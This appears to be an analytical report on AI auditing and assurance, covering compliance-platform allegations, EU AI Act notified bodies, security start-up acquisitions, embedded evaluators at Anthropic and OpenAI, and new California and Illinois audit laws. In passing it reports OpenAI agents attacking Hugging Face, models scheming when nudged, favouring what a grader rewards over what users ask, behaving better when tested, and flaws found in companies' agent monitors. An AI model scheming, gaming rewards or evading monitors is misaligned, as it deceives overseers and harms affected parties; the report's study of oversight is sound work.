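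Carl Mayes, the AICPA's head of ethics and firm quality, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms were "leaning too heavily" on these platforms without applying the professional judgement that the standards require. Under new guidance, peer reviewers should read several SOC 2 files from firms that produce many, according to CertPro. This is a sensible check because copied conclusions may be easier to spot across several files than in one. Thoropass, which competes with the cheap providers, complains that too many treat the audit as a formality.

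Peer review is a weak remedy, though, because accounting firms review one another. SOC 2 work has no independent inspector like the PCAOB.

The most serious accusations concern Delve, a start-up that automated compliance work and had been valued at $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client alleged that Delve had produced fake compliance reports and used auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also reports an allegation that audit conclusions were written before the periods they covered had ended.

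Delve denies this, saying that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up programme Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". An Inc. newsletter names three clients that said they were moving to rival platforms. This coverage shows that the accusations had consequences, but does not establish that they are true.

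Delve's defence points to a weakness in the system even if every accusation is false. The platform says the auditor is responsible for the opinion, while the auditor may rely on evidence that the platform collected. A customer who reads the report can't easily tell whether anybody checked that evidence independently. One simple test would be to compare the date each conclusion was drafted with the last day of the audit period.

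The same thing could happen to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, since much of the evidence for them also consists of policies and records that software can generate. It would be harder with AIUC-1, because a template can't make an agent resist an attack. But a company could still tune its agent to the known tests.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will require outside examinations for only some of the AI it classes as "high-risk". AI falls into that class if it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs a third-party check under other EU laws, or if someone uses it in one of eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing.

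In seven of those eight areas, the developer checks its own system. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications has to manage risks, keep technical records and declare that it complies, but it does not need a notified body. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a developer needs a notified body unless it fully applies official European standards, and the committees writing those standards are behind schedule. If the police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace any of these steps.

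A notified body can look much deeper than an ISO certifier. It can examine the training data, run its own tests and, if other evidence is not enough, inspect the model itself. A buyer would learn more about the product from these checks, but the notified body needs staff who can do them.

Notified bodies will mostly assess the AI in the regulated products they already certify. For example, the body that certifies X-ray-reading software as a safe medical device will also check its AI. This gives BSI and the TÜV companies a large advantage over AI specialists, which would need to learn medical device law and be designated as notified bodies. Certification of medical AI is therefore likely to be about as concentrated as certification of medical devices.

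The EU has postponed the rules for the eight sensitive areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Governments were not ready either. Many missed an August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that choose notified bodies, and governments had designated few bodies, if any, under the AI Act when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

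More time should reduce the risk of a queue like the one for medical devices, but it also gives certifiers less reason to hire now. Medical notified bodies cut their assessment staff after a similar extension. For most ordinary AI products, European law will create little demand for third-party assurance even after 2028, and customers and insurers will decide how strict that assurance has to be.

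### Who has bought the testing start-ups

Few companies that issue certificates for AI have merged or been bought, but larger companies have bought many of the start-ups that built testing tools.

| Year of announcement | Start-up | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gryphon Scientific | Deloitte | Undisclosed |
| 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $400 million |
| 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650–700 million |
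| 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million |
| 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million |
| 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million |
| 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | Undisclosed |

Cisco and the other four security and networking companies paid roughly $1.8 billion in total for the start-ups they bought. They wanted products that find weaknesses in AI systems and block attacks on them, which they sell to existing customers along with firewalls and other defences. A start-up that might have become an independent tester instead has its technology built into the buyer's product. The new owner may also be biased towards finding problems rather than overlooking them, because a company that sells both the test and the protection earns more when the test finds something alarming.

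Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific, whose staff had helped Anthropic test whether its models could assist someone trying to make a biological weapon. Few people have this expertise, so the purchase gave one of the Big Four a route from ordinary company audits into the assessment of advanced models. Testing, inspection and certification (TIC) companies buy specialist laboratories in a similar way.

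OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises the clearest question about independence, because companies use Promptfoo's tool to compare models from different developers, including OpenAI. The tool sends prompts to one or more models, scores the answers and generates attacks. When OpenAI announced the deal in March 2026, it promised to keep the tool's public code open, so anyone can read it, run the tests on their own computers or develop a separate version.

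Open code protects users against crude tricks, such as a hidden bonus for OpenAI's models, but it protects them less against a biased choice of tests. Suppose Tarn's model and OpenAI's each have ten serious weaknesses, and the standard test set covers eight of Tarn's but only four of OpenAI's. Tarn's model would look twice as bad, even though every score was accurate. This could happen without OpenAI intending it, because its staff know most about the weaknesses in their own models and may have fixed those before adding the tests.

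Nobody has shown that OpenAI has biased the tool in this way, and OpenAI's money and knowledge of models could improve the tests. But rivals may now hesitate to share newly discovered attacks with Promptfoo, since doing so would show a competitor where their models fail. An outside assurer that relies on the tool also relies on OpenAI's choice of tests, even if it is otherwise independent. The assurer can limit the problem by publishing the version it used and adding tests from a supplier that no developer owns, although fewer of these suppliers remain each time a developer buys one.

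## Outside assessment of the most advanced models

Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and only a few outside organisations can assess those models in any depth. Until recently, these evaluators mostly tested each model shortly before its release. In late 2026 some of them began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they can see internal models and records that outsiders had rarely seen.

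### Why evaluators moved inside

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that the American and British government institutes and three private evaluators had tested its o3 model. Outsiders also tested whether GPT-5 could hack computers, plan laboratory work or deceive the people overseeing it.

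Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. A company may use a new model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise during that time. Many risks depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

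Apollo has an interest in the argument for embedding evaluators because it wants to be one, but an incident in the summer of 2026 supports the argument. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, long before the final version that evaluators usually saw. On 12 September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

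### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give this access to six people from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, but both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

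OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four evaluators, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, during training, in tests or in everyday use within the company.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run.
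- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will check whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little to rely on.

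| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records and internal tests |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
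| Conflict rules | No shares in Anthropic and no dependence on it | Disclosure of conflicts, and cooling-off periods |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Delay | First report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
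| Describing limits | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected theirs |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because the main argument for embedding evaluators was that dangers can arise before release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will see at least one such model. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's management will read them even though the public won't.

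Apollo faces a different restriction when it talks to employees. For example, if an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a safety monitor for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

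Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Without it, readers would not know that anything was missing. Even when they do know, they can't tell whether a company withheld evidence to hide a fault or only to keep a useful training method from its rivals.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made seven agreements with six organisations. If each agreement counts equally, METR has two-sevenths of this small market and the other five have one-seventh each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is then about 1,837, just above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Developers have even less choice than this suggests, because the evaluators do such different work. For example, a developer that wanted a check for biological risks could hardly replace SecureBio with Goodfire.

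### Other developers and the government institutes

Less is known about outside assessment at the other large developers. Google and Meta took part in an earlier METR pilot along with Anthropic and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. Each also provided unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then a public report after the companies approved which confidential facts the public report could include.

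The pilot covered four rivals at about the same time with similar questions, which no agreement with a single developer can do. METR designed it to be repeated periodically rather than at each model release. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced an embedded programme since. METR lists Amazon as a past partner, but not SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Google, Meta and SpaceX have all promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges.

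The British and American governments have their own institutes, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither relies on developers' fees, so losing a client would not threaten its income, but the position of both depends on politics. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI was about to get a new director. The British institute also supports private evaluators and helps fund METR.

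### Why there are so few evaluators

Good evaluators need to know how companies train models, how models can behave differently when tested, and how to find faults that nobody has described before. Few people can do this, and developers want to hire them too. METR's website lists 25 technical staff outside its leadership, so the six people at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that number.

The work is also expensive. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in August using about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. In October METR estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million.

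METR has more money than most non-profits. Its *Updates* records that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In November 2025, it was still seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work (METR, 2025). But $71 million would pay for at most seven of the rigorous inquiries, even if METR did nothing else.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading developers. Its funders include foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Donations have probably made METR more independent, but they have probably also made it harder for paid competitors to appear, because a new commercial evaluator would have to charge for work that METR does free. Some evaluators could earn money from other products. Apollo offers a monitoring product called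 Watcher, and Transluce has a tool called Docent for analysing the behaviour of agents.

New evaluators must also pay for security. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credits. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer would take a considerable risk by showing its secrets to a new evaluator with five employees and no security team.

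An evaluator with money, people and good security still needs the developer's permission. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for. A developer will prefer evaluators that have already kept its secrets, and a newcomer can't show that it can keep secrets until some developer gives it access. Small credit rating agencies faced a similar circular problem when they sought recognition from the SEC.

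### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the best test so far of how independent an evaluator can be inside a developer. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Such a speed-up could be dangerous if models improve faster than people can learn to control them.

METR's assessment was quite small for such a large question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or little more than half a year's work for one person. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

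METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

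METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what this meant for the company's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

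One part of the disagreement came to light only because METR had read a private version of Anthropic's report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was true but misleading, and nobody outside the company could have discovered this from public documents. Similarly, TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud at PIP partly because its auditors relied on papers that PIP had prepared.

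METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, which it did not think adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and said that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access later that year, so METR kept the client despite its criticism.

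The finding about speed is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. Amodei had also been warning about the pace of AI himself. METR's view on the threshold is better evidence, because METR questioned how Anthropic had applied its own safety policy.

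The redactions are the main reason for doubt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research would help a rival. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

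Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that readers should be able to form their own views on the hard scientific questions and need to trust only that the evaluator is not lying. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. METR's November assessment did not meet Cotra's standard for its most important evidence.

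Future reports may do better than the November assessment, because most of the work on it took place before METR's new access began in October. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, whereas in announcing the new access it promised narrow redactions. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's interpretation without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals.

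### Friends, customers and dismissed researchers

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is not really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people being audited.

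METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. Disclosure lets readers be more sceptical, but it does not remove the bias. Familiarity seemed to make factory auditors more lenient, and friendships could have a similar effect here. But a rule against evaluators with friends at a developer could exclude many of the people able to do the work. METR has criticised Anthropic in its reviews despite its ties to the company, though those ties might still affect how harsh it is.

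Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic could end METR's access, though that might embarrass the company somewhat.

Accenture has fewer of these social ties but more commercial ones. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and Accenture seems a poor fit for the operational requirement.

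A contract worth $200 million a year would be less than 1% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion, far below the usual thresholds for a threat to independence. But Enron's share of Arthur Andersen's revenue was also far below those thresholds. The people at Accenture who evaluate Anthropic may depend on the contract for most of their work, and their colleagues elsewhere in the company need good terms for Claude Code.

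Anthropic says that the money should ideally come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture's size also gives it an advantage over the non-profits. It could train and deploy many more evaluators than METR or Apollo, if it can find enough people who understand the models.

Goodfire had a different conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A company that hopes for such an offer has good reason to please the likely buyer. Goodfire's refusal suggests independence, but it could still be sold later.

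The relationship between OpenAI and METR has also been tense. OpenAI dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR. A company has to protect its secrets, and an evaluator that received them outside an agreed channel could lose the trust of every developer. But employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may say less to evaluators, even in conversations that OpenAI allows.

The pilot's rules could make this worse. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to speak up under these rules.

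Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers this far from the access Altman promised. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements on what they learn informally.

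The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce, which agreed to the terms, says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but still welcomes the pilot because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### Different methods or a standard test

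Evaluators differ in what they look for, which has improved their methods. In December 2024 Apollo Research tested six leading models for "scheming", or secretly pursuing their own goals, and found that several could do it when strongly nudged. By July 2026 it was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. Apollo and OpenAI have also shown that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what a user asks for.

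METR has found faults that no test of a model alone would reveal. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI and again found several. These results suggest that the companies' own staff had missed faults that a skilled outsider could find quickly.

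Rivalry between evaluators may have contributed little to the new testing methods. Evaluators rarely compete for the same task, and most of the new methods came from specialists who had donations or a developer's help. A market with only one evaluator would still be worse, because an organisation that studies deception may never think to test the monitoring system. If two evaluators with independent methods each find 60% of the serious faults, together they find 84% (1 − 0.4²), but the second adds nothing if it uses the same method and misses the same faults.

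A standard test would also let an insurer compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's, and a second evaluator could repeat the work and expect a similar result. New evaluators could compete without first inventing a method. A developer would gain less by choosing the evaluator whose method gave it the most favorable results.

METR's November assessment shows both why a common measure would be useful and why it could mislead. The growth rate of 1.9 times came from an index Anthropic built. When METR included models from all developers, the rate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models to well-known tests more than Anthropic does. If the second explanation is right, a standard test would partly measure how hard each company had trained for it.

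Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra argues that evaluators should act more like scientists, trying many ways to produce new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Outsiders could then judge which evaluators are competent, and developers would find it harder to rely on friendly ones. This approach seems right for questions about how models might behave, but it applies less to simple factual promises, such as a limit on who can handle a model's weights.

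Evaluators can also standardise the conditions of their work without standardising the tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI and which access requests OpenAI approved or refused. If METR and Accenture did the same at Anthropic, readers could compare how much each evaluator could see, even though they used different methods.

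## Laws and pledges on who may audit AI

METR, Apollo Research and the other embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies invited them. During 2026, American lawmakers and the White House began to set their own terms for outside audits. Some of the new rules and pledges commit a company to hiring an outside auditor, others specify who may work as one, and only a few would do both.

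| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who needs an auditor | Who admits auditors | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | The six companies that signed | Nobody | A committee of the company's board |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody | A state agency | Left open |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Nobody, unless another law requires an audit | A state agency, which registers them | The audited company |
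| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Apparently nobody | The developer and state officials; the public gets a summary |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Large frontier developers | A federal agency | The same agency; the public gets combined results |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | Developers that signed | Nobody | The EU's AI Office |

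### Four weeks to hire an auditor

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board reads the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

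The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their controls, so a company may hire its auditor a month before it decides what the auditor should check.

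The auditor's job has become less clear too. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. But the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes an internal team and an external auditor that will both "monitor model safety". An auditor that monitors Tarn's models every day becomes one of Tarn's controls, so it could hardly give an independent opinion on whether they work.

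Desai objects that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. For example, Google could give specialists months of access to its internal models, while Meta could pay a consultancy to read its policies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of the auditors' work. The objection is right, even though these requirements would suit Desai's own firm, Schellman.

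Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps rely on the evaluators they already have. The other four may need to find an evaluator within four weeks, and few specialists have spare staff. A large accounting or consulting firm can assemble a team much faster, even if few of the team have tested an advanced model. The deadline therefore favours large firms that already have a contract with the developer.

The government may still supply the missing definitions. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force starts work and tells labs to report* that two officials run a working group on the Accord, and that the task force gave itself 120 days from 15 October to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, about six weeks after the companies should have chosen their auditors. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The signatories have also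 promised to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, so the audited companies may write the criteria themselves.

### California's recognised experts

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a class of recognised experts called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register for ordinary AI auditors.

The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them, so the first recognised IVOs may not appear until after that date. Companies, universities and non-profits can apply for recognition. Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the tests and methods they propose to use.

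An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO depends on that company for its operations or management. Accenture uses Anthropic's programming tool heavily, which could count against it both here and under Anthropic's own criteria. The law does not limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client.

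Grounds for losing recognition include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Including cybersecurity is sensible, but good security could be expensive for small organisations.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, and on changes to its governance and funding that could affect its independence. If it redacts anything, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. But the law does not require an IVO to publish its findings about a particular company.

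Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and his office calls it a voluntary framework. No company has to hire an IVO, so any demand must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the courts. Suppose a patient sues Tarn because its software invented a symptom. If Tarn has had an audit under a standard identified through SB 813, the court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. This gives Tarn a reason to buy an audit and to want a favourable result.

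It also gives Tarn a reason to shop around for a more favorable IVO. SB 813 does not require a company to disclose that another IVO raised objections, whereas European makers of medical devices must declare earlier refusals. The patient's lawyers might obtain the other IVOs' opinions, but only if they know to ask for them.

Clients can shop among IVOs more easily because each IVO proposes its own methods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed an earlier version of the bill, in which a seven-member commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for AI. Legislators removed the commission and its standards in August. IVOs can now offer clients new methods without waiting for a committee, but two IVOs may honestly reach different verdicts on the same model, and the client can choose between them.

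### A register that anyone can join

AB 1405 covers more auditors than SB 813 and requires less of them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit is an audit, paid or free, of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

This definition probably leaves out some of the most important work. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an auditor who checks whether Tarn complies would probably have to register. The evaluator who finds that Tarn's model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks probably would not have to, because that work tests the model rather than Tarn's controls.

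The signed text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to provide their contact details, any accreditations, a short description of their services and the procedures they follow. It does not require them to pass an exam or show that their methods find faults. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where suitable ones exist.

The rules on independence are more detailed. An auditor may not examine its own work or accept a client if another interest would impair its judgement, though a reasonable fee does not count as such an interest. It may not assign an employee to an audit if that person was responsible for the same subject at the client within the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred individual auditors from joining a client in the 12 months after an audit. The final law bans such moves only while the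 person is working on the audit, so an individual auditor could join Tarn days after signing a favourable report on it.

The client receives a report that must include the results, suggested remedies and any important gaps in the auditor's access. This last requirement resembles Apollo and Transluce's right to explain how restrictions affected their findings. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report, so the hospital that buys Tarn's software will see only what Tarn chooses to show it.

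Enforcement depends mainly on complaints. After receiving one, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. A company that has just received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and most other people will never see the report. The law helps by protecting employees of the auditor who report misconduct, but it does not provide for the routine inspections that company auditors face or the random rechecks that worked in Gujarat. The lack of such checks seems a more serious weakness than the easy entry requirements, because even a well-qualified auditor may do careless work if nobody checks it.

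Registration could also become expensive, because the agency may charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. Suppose the register costs $5 million a year to run. If auditors shared the full cost equally, each would pay $100,000 a year if there were 50 of them, or $10,000 if there were 500. A $100,000 fee would be 5% of annual revenue for a firm with $2 million in revenue, but 0.005% for one with $2 billion. The agency could avoid much of this problem by basing fees on firm size or recovering only part of its costs.

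Accountants have a further advantage. A licensed accounting firm must register, but it satisfies the law's main rules on reports and independence if it follows its own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy, which already regulates these firms, investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, but it lets KPMG use procedures it has had for years, while a specialist start-up has to create new ones.

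### Why OpenAI and its trade association disagreed

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and EY, opposed both laws. In a letter of 25 August, BSA (2026) argued that SB 813 was premature because California had not decided which uses of AI needed outside verification or what an audit should examine. It preferred international standards and risk assessments by the companies themselves.

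BSA also complained that the criteria were too weak. SB 813 does not require an IVO to have minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, yet customers and courts may trust an organisation because the state has recognised it. BSA's members would have to pay for many of the audits, so it is unsurprising that BSA prefers self-assessment. But its point about recognition is hard to dismiss, because investors valued the SEC's recognition of a credit rating agency even when the agency's ratings gave them no new information about a bond.

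Other trade associations told the legislature that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". This argument is somewhat circular, because auditors are reluctant to hire and train staff until companies have to buy audits, and legislators are reluctant to require audits until there are enough auditors. The committee's analysis lists several California bills that proposed compulsory audits. By July 2026 none had become law with that requirement intact, though SB 53 on frontier models and SB 243 on companion chatbots became law without it. Writing the rules for auditors first is a reasonable way to address the shortage of auditors, but rules alone do not bring them clients.

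Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI may want more outside scrutiny. It also has little to lose from laws that do not force it to buy an audit, and mandatory national requirements would impose the same costs on its rivals.

Some auditors wanted registration as well. BABL AI, which audits hiring software, supported an earlier version of AB 1405, and its founder testified for it. A register can give a serious small firm more credibility with customers who have never heard of it. Registration also makes it harder for later competitors to enter the market, so support from existing auditors is weak evidence that a rule will improve their work.

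### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further than California by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The act covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, probably fewer than a dozen companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

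Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that the developer complies with the law. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor's report must cover any important departures from the law's requirements, the company's internal controls, and the auditors' methods and conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

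This could make disagreements between developers and auditors matter much more. When METR questioned whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the company could decide how to respond. If an Illinois auditor found that a developer had failed to follow its published plan, the finding would go into a report that the state attorney general could use.

But the developer writes the plan that its auditor checks, so the audit may encourage developers to make vaguer promises unless the state enforces the law's requirements for the plan itself. An auditor could easily catch a company breaking a promise to pause training when a model completes 15 of 40 hacking tasks, but could hardly fault one that promised only to "respond appropriately" to dangerous results.

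The developer chooses its auditor, and the state does not appear to license auditors or punish bad ones. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has no settled standards. The phrase comes from accounting and may make accounting firms seem the obvious choice. They are well suited to checking whether a company kept its promises, but they would need technical help to judge whether the tests behind those promises were any good.

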